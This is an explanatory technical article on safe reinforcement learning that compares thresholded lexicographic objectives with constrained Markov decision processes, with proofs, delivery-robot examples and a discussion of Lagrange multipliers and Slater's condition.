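# Thresholded lexicographic objectives and constrained Markov decision processes: when they agree and where they differ

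## Two ways to write a safety requirement

Thresholded lexicographic objectives and constrained Markov decision processes are two ways to require that an agent be safe first and useful second. With a thresholded lexicographic objective, the designer ranks safety above usefulness but stops counting improvements in safety once safety reaches a chosen level. With a constrained Markov decision process, the designer sets a limit on harm and looks for the most useful behavior within it. Both are used mainly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behavior by trial and error. The two lead to the same behavior in many problems, but not in all.

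### Policies, returns and costs

Both approaches start from the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. At each step the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The transition probabilities depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each situation.

The return of an episode (one run from start to finish) is the sum of its rewards. Designers usually make later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that arrives after $t$ steps by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Because transitions involve chance, the same policy earns different returns in different episodes, so the standard objective is the average, or expected, return.

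To bring in safety, the designer adds a second signal, the cost, which measures harm or risk at each step: 1 for every collision, say. The costs of an episode add up to a total $C$ in the same way as the rewards do. For a policy $\pi$, the expected return $J_R$ and the expected cost $J_C$ are

$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[C],\quad C=\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t),$$

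where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward and $c$ the cost. Both averages run from a fixed starting state, or from a fixed distribution over starting states.

Work on constrained problems often limits a cost, while work on lexicographic problems maximizes every objective, so their signs often differ. From here on, lower cost is better, and the budget $d$ is the highest expected cost the designer allows. We can turn safety into an objective to maximize by defining the safety value of a policy as $-J_C(\pi)$ and the threshold as $-d$. For example, "expected cost at most 3" is the same requirement as "safety value at least −3".

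### The constrained MDP

A constrained MDP keeps the ordinary objective and narrows the set of policies:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d.$$

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) takes the model from Eitan Altman's 1999 book, which the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* also credits for several of the basic theorems. The problem is older than the book. *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998) cites work on control under constraints from as early as 1972.

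A policy is feasible if it meets the budget, and a budget is feasible if at least one policy can meet it. Only reward matters among feasible policies, so if $d=3$, an expected cost of 0.2 is no better than one of 2.9. No amount of reward makes up for going over the budget, even by a little. The definition doesn't rank policies that are over the budget against each other.

A designer can add more costs, each with its own budget, but all the constraints have equal priority. The designer cannot specify that the limit on collisions matters more than the limit on late deliveries.

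### The thresholded lexicographic objective

A lexicographic ordering of policies compares them by safety first and by reward only when they tie on safety, just as a dictionary uses the second letter of words only when their first letters match. Without a threshold, this is a strict lexicographic ordering, and any gain in safety, however small, outranks any gain in reward. Exact ties are rare when safety is a real number that depends on probabilities, so reward may hardly ever affect the choice of policy under a strict ordering.

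*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) gives a rule for comparing two policies on any number of objectives. Every objective except the last has a threshold $\tau_i$, and any value above $\tau_i$ is clipped to $\tau_i$. This clipping is meant to create ties, since two policies that both reach a threshold count as equal on that objective. The clipped values are then compared in order of importance, and the policy with the higher value on the first objective where they differ ranks higher. If all the clipped values tie, the policy with the higher unclipped value on the last objective ranks higher.

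With one safety objective and one reward, the clipped safety value is

$$\min(-J_C(\pi),\,-d)=-\max(J_C(\pi),\,d).$$

So policy $\pi$ ranks above policy $\pi'$ if $\max(J_C(\pi),d)$ is smaller than $\max(J_C(\pi'),d)$, or if the two are equal and $J_R(\pi)$ is larger than $J_R(\pi')$. With $d=3$ again, expected costs of 0.2 and 2.9 both become 3, so the policies tie on safety and the one with the higher expected reward ranks higher. Expected costs of 4 and 5 stay as they are, so the policy with cost 4 ranks higher regardless of reward. The constrained MDP does not rank those two policies. But the two formulations have the same optimal policies as long as some policy meets the budget.

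Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to the "hierarchical optimization criteria" of Waltz and credit Gábor and colleagues with bringing it into reinforcement learning. Gábor and colleagues' 1998 paper begins with a constrained problem. A hungry donkey, "Leibniz's ass", stands midway between two plates of food. If it goes to one plate, a thief may take the other. The donkey can't bear to lose either, so it stays where it is and starves. A reasonable compromise is to lose as few plates as possible while eating at least $R_{crit}$, the amount it needs to stay alive. Gábor and colleagues recast this as a ranking that compares policies first by expected food, cut off at $R_{crit}$, and then by the number of plates stolen.

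A note dated 2004 on the revised paper reports a problem with the original conversion of the constrained problem into an unconstrained one. The revised version clips the food value in each state so that policies can be evaluated step by step. This gives only a lower bound on the clipped value the donkey gets, and Gábor and colleagues concede that the approximation may lose optimal solutions of the original problem.

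### Thresholds and slack

A threshold is an absolute level, while slack is a tolerance measured from the best attainable value of the objective. Tercan and Prabhu illustrate the difference with travel time. "I need to get there in 30 minutes" is a threshold, and "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could" is a slack. If roadworks raise the fastest possible time to 40 minutes, no trip can meet the threshold, but the slack now allows trips of up to 48 minutes.

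Slack has a practical advantage when an agent must learn its values from experience. Li and Czarnecki started with the fixed thresholds of the 1998 method but abandoned them, partly because the values their neural network learned were too inaccurate to compare with a fixed number. Their version accepts an action if its estimated value is close enough to that of the best action in the same state. However, Tercan and Prabhu report that Wray and colleagues proved that their own slack-based method converges to the desired policy, but only for suitably chosen slacks, which are generally too tight to express what a user wants.

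Authors do not always distinguish between the terms. *LPPG-RL* (2025), a paper on a lexicographic learning method, describes the 2022 work of Skalse and colleagues as a "unified thresholded framework". Tercan and Prabhu classify the same work as strict ordering, because its method requires very small slacks and does not treat all values above a threshold as equal. Readers comparing results therefore need to check which objective each method optimizes.

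### A delivery robot with three routes

In an invented example, a delivery robot chooses one of three routes. This choice is the whole episode, so discounting has no effect.

| Route | Reward | Cost | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 6 | always 0 | 0 |
| Corridor | 6.5 | always 1 | 1 |
| Shortcut | 10 | 20 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 2 |

The detour is slow and harmless. The robot always gets in people's way a little in the corridor. The shortcut is usually fine, but the robot has a serious accident on one trip in ten.

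Under strict lexicographic ordering, the robot takes the detour because its expected cost is 0 and every other route's is higher. It would still take the detour if the reward for the corridor were 6,000.

Let the budget be $d=1$, and suppose for now that the robot must commit to a single route. In the constrained MDP, only the detour and the corridor are feasible, so the robot takes the corridor for its reward of 6.5. It also takes the corridor under the thresholded lexicographic objective. The clipped safety values are −1 for the detour and the corridor and −2 for the shortcut, so the detour and the corridor tie on safety, and the corridor has the higher reward. With $d=2$, all three routes tie on safety, and the robot takes the shortcut under either formulation.

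A slack of 1 also selects the corridor, because the lowest attainable cost is 0 and the slack allows up to 1 more. If the detour closes for repairs, the lowest attainable cost rises to 1, so the same slack allows up to 2 and the robot switches to the shortcut. With a budget of 1, it would stay in the corridor. Whether the switch is sensible depends on what the 1 represents. If it came from an estimate of how much harm people will tolerate, closing the detour is no reason to allow more.

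### Why not a weighted sum

The obvious alternative is to weight cost by $\lambda$ and maximize $J_R(\pi)-\lambda J_C(\pi)$. If reward and cost have the same discount factor, this weighted sum is the expected return of a single combined reward, so any standard algorithm can optimize it. Tercan and Prabhu accept that it can be the better method when the objectives are in comparable units, such as sums of money. Gábor and colleagues call it another reasonable compromise for the donkey and say they do not want to argue against it.

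A car should be quick, avoid collisions, obey traffic rules and keep its passengers comfortable. One reason Li and Czarnecki give for separating these objectives is that it is hard to write a single reward that weighs them all as the designer intends. Most designers would find it easier to say how much risk is acceptable than how many minutes of travel time a collision is worth.

A weight also fixes the exchange rate between reward and safety, but not the resulting level of safety. With $\lambda=3$ the detour scores 6, the corridor 3.5 and the shortcut 4, so the robot takes the detour. If the reward for the shortcut rises from 10 to 15, perhaps because customers now pay more for speed, the shortcut scores 9. The robot then takes the shortcut and starts having accidents on one trip in ten, although nobody has changed the weight. A budget of 1 rules out the shortcut whatever its reward.

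Some policies cannot be selected by a weighted sum, whatever the weight. The corridor beats the detour only if $6.5-\lambda>6$, so $\lambda$ must be below 0.5. It beats the shortcut only if $6.5-\lambda>10-2\lambda$, so $\lambda$ must be above 3.5. No weight meets both conditions. The robot takes the shortcut when $\lambda$ is below 2 and the detour when it is above 2, and it never takes the corridor, although no other single route is at least as good on both counts. Tercan and Prabhu state that, in general, a weighted sum can reach only a subset of the Pareto-optimal policies, which are those that no other policy improves on in one objective without doing worse in another. They add that some nonlinear ways of combining the objectives can reach all of them but are hard for a designer to specify.

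A budget of $d=1$ would still rule out a route with expected cost 1.01 and a reward of 1,000, which most people would want to consider before rejecting. A hard limit suits cases where the designer has a reason for that particular level, such as a regulation or a known tolerance of the equipment.

### What the two definitions leave open

After picking one of the formulations and a value for $d$, a designer still has to choose which statistic of the cost to limit, which policies to allow, where to check the threshold, and what should happen if no policy can meet it.

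Both definitions above use expected cost, and with $d=2$ this allows the shortcut, even though one trip in ten has a cost of ten times the budget. Wachi and colleagues list seven common ways to write the constraint. Some limit an average, such as expected total cost or expected time in unsafe states. One limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. Others require the total cost, or the cost of each step, to stay below a limit with probability one. Any of these could replace expected cost in either formulation.

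*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* allows all policies, including randomized and history-dependent ones. Li and Czarnecki define thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, the best-known learning method for these objectives, over deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. In the robot example, tossing a coin to choose between the detour and the shortcut has expected cost 1, the same as the corridor, and a higher expected reward. The corridor is therefore the right answer for $d=1$ only if the designer rules out randomized policies.

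A constrained MDP measures cost once, from the start of the episode, while thresholded lexicographic Q-learning applies its threshold again in every state the agent reaches. A policy can therefore be within budget on average from the start and still pass through states from which the expected cost is far above the budget. The abstract of *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports the related result that a limit on expected frequencies of states and actions can produce a unique optimal policy that violates Bellman's principle of optimality, the rule that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. This does not happen when the limits apply to each realized path.

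The remaining case is a budget that no policy can meet. If the detour and the corridor were both closed and the budget were 1, the constrained MDP would have no solution, and the designer would have to specify separately what the robot should do. Under the thresholded lexicographic objective, the robot would take the shortcut, because it would be the safest route left. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses the same fallback in its action-selection procedure. When no available action reaches the threshold, the agent keeps the actions with the highest estimated value and moves on to the next objective.

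## When the two formulations have the same solutions

Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies the designer allows. Suppose the constrained MDP and the thresholded lexicographic objective are both defined over $\Pi$, with the same expected cost $J_C$, expected reward $J_R$, starting distribution and budget $d$. If at least one policy in $\Pi$ meets the budget, the two problems have the same optimal policies.

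### The proof for two objectives

The clipped safety value of a policy is $-\max(J_C(\pi),d)$. It equals $-d$ when the policy is feasible, meaning $J_C(\pi)\le d$, and is lower otherwise. Since some policy is feasible, the policies that maximize the clipped value are exactly the feasible ones.

A policy that exceeds the budget therefore cannot be optimal, and the thresholded objective ranks feasible policies by expected reward alone. Its optimal policies are the feasible policies with the highest expected reward, which are by definition the solutions to the constrained MDP.

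The proof holds for any set of options $\Pi$ and any two numbers $J_C$ and $J_R$ attached to each option, not only for Markov decision processes. It would also hold if both problems limited the probability of an accident instead of the expected cost. It fails if one problem limits the probability and the other the expected cost, because "feasible" then means something different in each.

The result covers only optimal policies, because the constrained MDP does not rank policies that exceed the budget. A learning algorithm may spend much of its training among such policies, so the choice of formulation can affect how it reaches a solution even when both formulations have the same solutions.

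### The effective budget

If no policy meets the budget, the two formulations part, but changing the budget restores the match. Let $c^*$ be the lowest expected cost that any policy in $\Pi$ can attain, and define the effective budget as

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\max(d,\,c^*).$$

The thresholded lexicographic objective with threshold $-d$ always has the same optimal policies as the constrained MDP with budget $d_{\text{eff}}$.

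The smallest possible value of $\max(J_C(\pi),d)$ is $\max(c^*,d)=d_{\text{eff}}$. A policy reaches this value exactly when $\max(J_C(\pi),d)\le d_{\text{eff}}$, which is equivalent to $J_C(\pi)\le d_{\text{eff}}$ because $d\le d_{\text{eff}}$. So the policies that tie for best on clipped safety are those within the effective budget, and the lexicographic objective ranks them by reward.

If $d\ge c^*$, the effective budget is $d$, as in the earlier proof. If $d<c^*$, every policy has a cost greater than $d$, so clipping leaves all the costs unchanged and only the policies with cost $c^*$ remain.

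Strict lexicographic ordering and slack take the same form, with different budgets:

| Objective | Budget of the matching constrained MDP |
|---|---|
| Threshold at $-d$ | $\max(d,c^*)$ |
| Strict lexicographic ordering | $c^*$ |
| Slack of $\delta$ | $c^*+\delta$ |

A strict lexicographic ordering first keeps only the policies with the lowest attainable cost, so it is equivalent to a constrained problem whose budget equals that cost. A threshold at or below that cost has the same effect. For example, if costs cannot be negative, a threshold of 0 always gives the strict ordering.

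Slack has to be measured from the fixed reference point $c^*$, because measuring it between pairs of policies can make the ranking circular. Suppose any two policies with costs within 1 of each other tied on safety, and take three policies with costs 0, 0.8 and 1.6 and rewards 1, 2 and 3. The second policy would beat the first on reward, and the third would beat the second on reward, but the first would beat the third on safety, so no policy would be best.

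The earlier delivery robot example illustrates the formula. The robot must again commit to a single route. Each entry gives the effective budget followed by the robot's choice.

| Objective | Detour open ($c^*=0$) | Detour closed ($c^*=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, $d=1$ | 1, corridor | 1, corridor |
| Threshold, $d=0$ | 0, detour | 1, corridor |
| Strict ordering | 0, detour | 1, corridor |
| Slack of 1 | 1, corridor | 2, shortcut |

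With $d=1$, both formulations select the corridor whether the detour is open or closed. With $d=0$ and the detour closed, the constrained MDP has no solution under the designer's own budget, but under the effective budget it selects the corridor, as the thresholded objective does.

### More than two ranked objectives

Suppose there are $K$ objectives in order of importance, written as expected costs $J_1,\dots,J_K$, with reward entering as a negative cost. Every objective except the last has a budget $d_i$. The two-objective argument then applies once per objective. Start with all allowed policies, $\Pi_0=\Pi$, and for $i=1,\dots,K-1$ compute

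$$m_i=\min_{\pi\in\Pi_{i-1}}J_i(\pi),\qquad b_i=\max(d_i,m_i),\qquad \Pi_i=\{\pi\in\Pi_{i-1}: J_i(\pi)\le b_i\}.$$

Here $m_i$ is the lowest cost on objective $i$ among the policies that remain, and $b_i$ is the effective budget for that objective. The optimal policies are those in $\Pi_{K-1}$ with the lowest $J_K$. Finding each $m_i$ means solving a constrained MDP, because it requires minimizing the cost on objective $i$ under the budgets already set.

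Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein proposed a procedure of this kind in 2015 for problems with slack. They built on the lexicographic MDP of Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, who had in mind cases such as the driver of a semi-autonomous car who wants both a short trip and little manual driving. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, restate the procedure under the name CM-Map. They apply it to stochastic shortest path problems, in which the agent pays costs until it reaches a goal state. CM-Map runs as follows:

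1. Minimize the cost of objective 1 with no budgets. If the lowest cost is $V_1^*$ and the slack is $\delta_1$, set the budget $\hat c_1=V_1^*+\delta_1$.
2. Minimize the cost of objective 2 subject to $\hat c_1$, and set $\hat c_2=V_2^*+\delta_2$ in the same way.
3. Continue down the list, keeping every budget already set, and return the policy that solves the last problem.

To use thresholds instead of slack, replace the rule for the budgets with $\hat c_i=\max(d_i,V_i^*)$. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

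Some policy always meets all the budgets that CM-Map sets. The policy that solves the problem for objective $i$ meets all the earlier budgets, and its cost on objective $i$ is $V_i^*$, which is within the new budget of $V_i^*+\delta_i$, so it is feasible for the next problem. Miura and colleagues use this step to prove that an optimal policy exists that reaches the goal with probability one. They count the guaranteed feasibility as an advantage over constrained problems, where a designer can set a budget too tight for any policy to meet.

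Their proof assumes that some policy reaches the goal with probability one from every state, and that any policy that may fail to do so has infinite cost on objective 1. The second assumption is awkward for a designer who ranks safety first. A robot that never leaves its charging station makes no deliveries but also has no collisions, so its collision cost is 0, not infinity. Miura and colleagues do allow such costs for lower-ranked objectives, and give hitting an object as an example. With discounting or a time limit, an optimal policy would exist even when collisions are ranked first. But if every trip carries some risk of collision, a strict ordering would keep the robot at its charging station.

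Each problem in the series can be solved as a linear program. Its unknowns $x_{s,a}$ are the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. One set of equations makes the expected number of arrivals in each state match the number of departures. The expected cost of objective $i$ is then a plain sum,

$$J_i=\sum_{s,a}x_{s,a}\,C_i(s,a),$$

where $C_i(s,a)$ is the cost of the action, so each budget adds one linear inequality. The policy takes each action in proportion to its share of the visits to the state, which means that it may randomize.

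Solving the series takes more computation than solving a single problem, and a plain linear program has to cover every state. Miura and colleagues replaced it with a search that generates only states that look relevant. On one simulated racetrack with a slack of 0.1 for each constrained objective, the linear programs took 362 seconds over 74,636 states, while the search took 23 seconds and generated 3,766. On a different track, the search generated more than half the states and took 160 seconds, while the linear programs took 54.

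### Finding the first threshold that fails

Tercan and Prabhu describe a shortcut for thresholds. If some policy meets all the thresholds, their order of importance doesn't affect the optimal policy, and the problem is a single constrained MDP. Otherwise, the main task is to find the largest $k$ such that some policy meets the $k$ most important thresholds together. The simplest way is to add constraints one at a time in order of importance until the problem becomes infeasible, which requires solving at most about $K$ constrained MDPs.

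Tercan and Prabhu mention binary search as an alternative. It works because any policy that meets the first $k+1$ thresholds also meets the first $k$, so adding thresholds to an infeasible list cannot make it feasible. With 16 thresholds, binary search needs at most five feasibility checks, while adding thresholds one by one can take up to 16.

Finding $k$ does not finish the problem when a threshold has failed. The agent should still bring objective $k+1$ as close to its threshold as the more important ones permit, and then optimize the remaining objectives in order. An invented example with three budgets and a reward shows why this matters:

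| Route | Collisions (budget 1) | Noise (budget 2) | Battery use (budget 5) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 6.5 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 0.8 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 0.9 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| E | 3 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

Routes A to D meet the collision budget, which eliminates E. None of the four meets the noise budget, so $k=1$. The lowest noise among them is 3, which becomes the effective budget and eliminates A. The battery budget then eliminates B. D has a higher reward than C, so it is the only optimal route under the thresholded lexicographic objective. If the designer stopped at the noise objective and chose the route with the highest reward among A to D, the robot would take B. It would take A if the designer dropped the noise objective but still applied the battery budget.

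Three routes tie at a noise level of 3 only because the example uses round numbers. When costs are real numbers that depend on probabilities, few policies may tie exactly at the minimum, so the objectives ranked below a failed threshold may have little effect on which policy is chosen. A designer who expects failures and cares about those objectives could add some slack to the effective budget.

*Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) credits Pineda and colleagues with showing the reverse, that a constrained MDP can be reduced to a sequence of lexicographic problems with slack. With one cost and a feasible budget $d$, the first problem minimizes the cost to find its minimum $c^*$, and the slack is then $d-c^*$.

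### Are they "qualitatively different"?

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, write that lexicographic optimization of two rewards is "qualitatively different" from maximizing one reward under a constraint on the other. They conclude that their algorithms will not, in general, learn the same policies as algorithms for constrained problems. Their claim is about strict ordering of the rewards, with at most a small tolerance.

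This is right if the designer fixes the budget in advance. In the robot example, a strict ordering selects the detour when it is open and the corridor when the detour is closed. A constrained MDP selects the detour only if its budget is below 1, but no route meets such a budget when the detour is closed. So no single budget makes the constrained MDP match the strict ordering in both situations.

The claim fails if the budget can depend on the environment. A designer can first minimize the cost to find $c^*$ and then use $c^*$ as the budget, which makes the optimal policies identical. One of Skalse and colleagues' algorithms works in much the same way. It optimizes the policy for the most important objective, records the value $k_1$ achieved, and then maximizes the next objective while keeping the first objective's value above $k_1-\tau$, where $\tau$ is a small tolerance. In practice, the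 algorithm updates the policy for all the objectives at once, but at different speeds, instead of finishing one before starting the next.

The algorithm enforces the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, which penalizes each unit of violation. This method relies on Slater's condition, which requires some policy to satisfy the constraint with slack. A strict ordering is a constrained MDP with a budget of exactly $c^*$, where no policy has slack because even the safest policy only just meets the constraint. Standard methods have more trouble at this budget than at any other feasible one, so Skalse and colleagues start with a positive tolerance $\tau$ and shrink it during training.

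Skalse and colleagues give a better reason for treating the two formulations separately: a designer may want the safest possible policy without knowing how safe a policy can be. To produce that policy, a constrained MDP needs the highest achievable level of safety as an input, whereas a lexicographic method finds it during optimization.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) proves that a finite problem with strictly ordered objectives and suitable discounting always has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. The paper contrasts this with constrained MDPs, where the best policy may have to randomize and may depend on where the agent starts.

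The effective budget explains this apparent counterexample to the equivalence. A strict ordering corresponds to the budget $c^*$, and with discounting, a policy can meet that budget only if it takes a cost-minimizing action in every state it may reach. Deleting all other actions leaves an ordinary MDP with reward as its only objective, which has a deterministic optimal policy. If the budget is above $c^*$, the agent can incur some extra cost, and the best states in which to incur it can depend on where it starts. The same is true for a thresholded objective with $d$ above $c^*$, so the difference comes more from the budget than from the formulation.

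In a path-planning illustration by Shakerinava and colleagues, the two formulations have the same solution. An agent has to reach a target, and an unsafe region lies across the direct route. Cost is the length of the path, and risk is the length inside the region. Strict ordering and a constraint of zero risk both give the path around the region. A penalty on risk, or a constraint that allows some risk, gives a shorter path through the region. The agreement at zero risk depends on a path around the region existing. If the region surrounded the target, no path would satisfy the zero-risk constraint, while strict ordering would give the path with the least risk.

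### Conditions to check

The two formulations have the same solutions if all of the following hold.

1. Some policy meets the budget. If none does, the match holds only with the effective budget in place of $d$.

2. If there are several budgets, some policy meets all of them together. If they conflict, only the thresholded objective has a way to resolve the conflict, which is by rank.

3. A lowest cost exists. This is automatic in a finite MDP with discounting, but not with infinitely many actions. If action $n$ has cost $1/n$ and the budget is 0, every action has a safer alternative, and neither formulation has a solution. *On Linear Programming for Constrained and Unconstrained Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes* (2019) proves that lexicographically optimal solutions exist for a class of problems with countably many actions and a limit on long-run average cost.

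4. Both problems limit the same statistic of the same cost, with the same discount factor. A limit on the average does not admit the same policies as a limit on each episode.

5. Both problems allow the same policies. If only one of them allows randomized policies, it may have a better solution that the other excludes.

6. Both problems measure cost from the same starting distribution, and only there. Suppose a robot starts at either of two depots with equal probability, and its expected cost is 0 from one and 2 from the other. It meets a budget of 1 on average but not from each depot. *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls its lexicographic method conservative for this reason, because the method checks the constraints for each possible initial state. Tercan and Prabhu's definition of an optimal policy goes further and compares policies from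 every state.

7. The algorithms find exact solutions. Skalse and colleagues prove that one of their methods converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if its tolerance is smaller than the smallest gap between the values of two actions, but a designer generally cannot know that gap in advance.

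## Thresholds that no policy can meet

Suppose that every trip by the delivery robot now has an extra cost of 0.5 and that the budget is $d=0.4$. The expected costs rise to 0.5 for the detour, 1.5 for the corridor and 2.5 for the shortcut. Every route is over the budget, and so is any random mixture of routes, because its expected cost is an average of these numbers and is therefore at least 0.5. The constrained MDP therefore has no solution.

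Under the thresholded lexicographic objective, the clipped safety values are −0.5, −1.5 and −2.5. The robot takes the detour, which has a reward of 6 and an expected cost 0.1 over the budget. It would also take the detour if the designer had set the budget to 0.5.

### What a Lagrangian learner does

A common way to solve a constrained MDP is to charge the agent a price $\lambda\ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier, for each unit of cost above the budget. The policy then maximizes the penalized score

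$$J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-d),$$

and after each policy update the algorithm adjusts the price with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big).$$

The price rises while the policy is over the budget and falls while it is under.

Suppose the robot starts with multiplier $\lambda=0$ and step size $\eta=0.1$, and always takes the route with the best score for the current $\lambda$. The shortcut scores best as long as $\lambda$ is below 2. Its cost is 2.1 over the budget, so each update adds 0.21, and after ten updates the multiplier is 2.1. The detour now scores best, but it is still 0.1 over the budget, so each further update adds 0.01. No route can bring the multiplier down. After another 1,000 updates it is 12.1, and it keeps rising for as long as training continues. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* describes the largest possible penalty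 on a policy that violates a constraint as infinite. Every policy here violates the constraint, so the largest possible penalty is infinite for all of them.

The robot's choice is still sensible, because in a finite MDP a large enough multiplier $\lambda$ always favors the policies with the lowest cost, and reward decides between those that tie. An exact learner whose budget no policy can meet therefore reaches the same solution as the lexicographic objective. A learner that has to estimate its costs may reach a different one, because an error of 0.01 in an estimated cost changes the penalized score by $0.01\lambda$. That is only 0.12 when $\lambda$ is 12.1, but after about 100,000 updates $\lambda$ is 1,000 and the same error changes the score by 10, which is more than the difference in reward between the routes.

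A high multiplier also takes time to fall. If the designer raised the budget to 2.5 when the multiplier was 12.1, the shortcut would be allowed, but the robot would stay on the detour for another 51 updates while the multiplier fell by 0.2 per update.

Designers can cap the multiplier to stop it from rising indefinitely, but the cap has to be high enough for the detour to score best. With a cap of 5, the robot still settles on the detour. With a cap of 1, it takes the shortcut forever, even though the shortcut has the highest expected cost of the three.

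### Slater's condition

Slater's condition requires some policy to be strictly below the budget. The size of the gap, usually written $\zeta$, limits how large the multiplier needs to be. Let $\bar\pi$ be a policy with expected cost $d-\zeta$, let $J_R^*$ be the best reward within the budget, and let $\lambda^*$ be an optimal multiplier, meaning one at which the highest penalized score equals $J_R^*$. The score of $\bar\pi$ at that price is $J_R(\bar\pi)+\lambda^*\zeta$, and it cannot exceed the highest score, so

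$$\lambda^*\le\frac{J_R^*-J_R(\bar\pi)}{\zeta}.$$

A designer who knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 10 can replace the numerator by 10. For the robot with the extra cost, the largest available gap is $\zeta=d-0.5$. If the robot may choose between routes at random, the bound and the true multipliers are:

| Budget $d$ | Gap $\zeta$ | Bound $10/\zeta$ | Optimal multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
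| 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 100 | 2 |
| 0.51 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | none | 2 and everything above |
| 0.4 | no feasible policy | none | none |

The true multiplier is 2 in the first three rows because switching from the detour to the shortcut adds 4 units of reward and 2 units of cost. The bound still grows because it depends on the gap.

With $d=0.5$, the budget equals the lowest attainable cost, so Slater's condition fails. An optimal multiplier still exists, because a finite constrained MDP is a linear program, and linear programming duality requires only that the program have an optimal solution. But the set of optimal multipliers is unbounded above. Every policy costs at least $d$, so increasing the multiplier cannot raise any policy's penalized score. The highest score also cannot fall below $J_R^*$, because the best feasible policy costs exactly $d$ and incurs no penalty.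 Any multiplier larger than an optimal one is therefore also optimal, and a bound with $\zeta$ in the denominator gives no information.

A gap of zero also leaves no room for estimation error. If the learner overestimates every cost by 0.01, an attainable budget of 0.5 looks unattainable and the multiplier starts to rise. With a budget of 0.6, the detour would still look feasible despite the same error.

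Slater's condition is not enough for some problems. In a robust constrained MDP, the policy must meet the budget under the worst of several possible transition models. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) cites a result that the usual duality fails in this setting because the worst model depends on the policy.

### What recent algorithms assume

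Algorithms from 2025 and 2026 mostly assume a positive gap, and many use its size as an input. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, assume that a single policy strictly satisfies all the constraints. They use the gaps to cap the multiplier for each constraint $i$ at a value proportional to $1/\zeta_i$, and after each update they reset any multiplier outside its range to the nearest allowed value. They guarantee that the final policy comes close to the optimal reward and violates the constraints by very little. If no policy can meet the budget, there is no gap from which to calculate the cap. If a designer guesses a gap and the resulting cap is too low, the learner may settle on the shortcut.

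*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) also caps every multiplier at a level $U$, which it assumes exceeds the largest optimal multiplier. This assumption fails when the budget is exactly $c^*$, the lowest attainable cost, because there is then no largest optimal multiplier.

Changing the penalty does not remove the problem. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a term that grows with the square of the violation, which makes training steadier, but its appendix still relies on positive gaps to bound the multipliers. In the robot example with $d=0.4$, the update would add 0.05 times the penalty parameter to the multiplier at every step on the detour, so the multiplier would again grow without bound.

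The gap also affects how much data an algorithm needs when it learns from samples. The goal may be relaxed feasibility, which lets the learned policy exceed the budget by a small amount, or strict feasibility, which does not. For strict feasibility, the algorithm aims for a tighter budget than the real one to leave a margin for its own errors. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) tightens the budget by four times the estimation error, and its strict guarantee requires that error to be at most $\zeta/6$, where $\zeta$ is the gap. The error can therefore be at most about 0.017 when the gap is 0.1, and it would have to be zero if there were no gap.

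*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives a strict guarantee for problems that limit the long-run average. Its bound on the number of samples grows as $1/\zeta^2$, so shrinking the gap $\zeta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the bound by 100.

Relaxed feasibility does not require a gap in the original problem. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) loosens the budget by a chosen amount $\tau$, and its bound on the total violation requires the cap on the multiplier to exceed $H/\tau$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. This fits the argument above, because if the original budget is feasible, some policy is at least $\tau$ below the loosened one, so $\tau$ can replace $\zeta$. However, every episode may then violate the original budget by about $\tau$. For the robot, raising the budget from 0.5 to 0.6 would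 restore Slater's condition, but raising it from 0.4 to 0.45 would leave the problem infeasible.

### Limits that conflict

Several limits can each be feasible while no policy meets them all. Suppose an agent has two options, and the limits on risk and noise are both 1:

| Option | Risk | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 |

Option A meets only the risk limit, and option B meets only the noise limit. Choosing between them at random violates both limits, because any chance of B puts the expected risk above 1 and any chance of A puts the expected noise above 1. The constrained MDP therefore has no solution.

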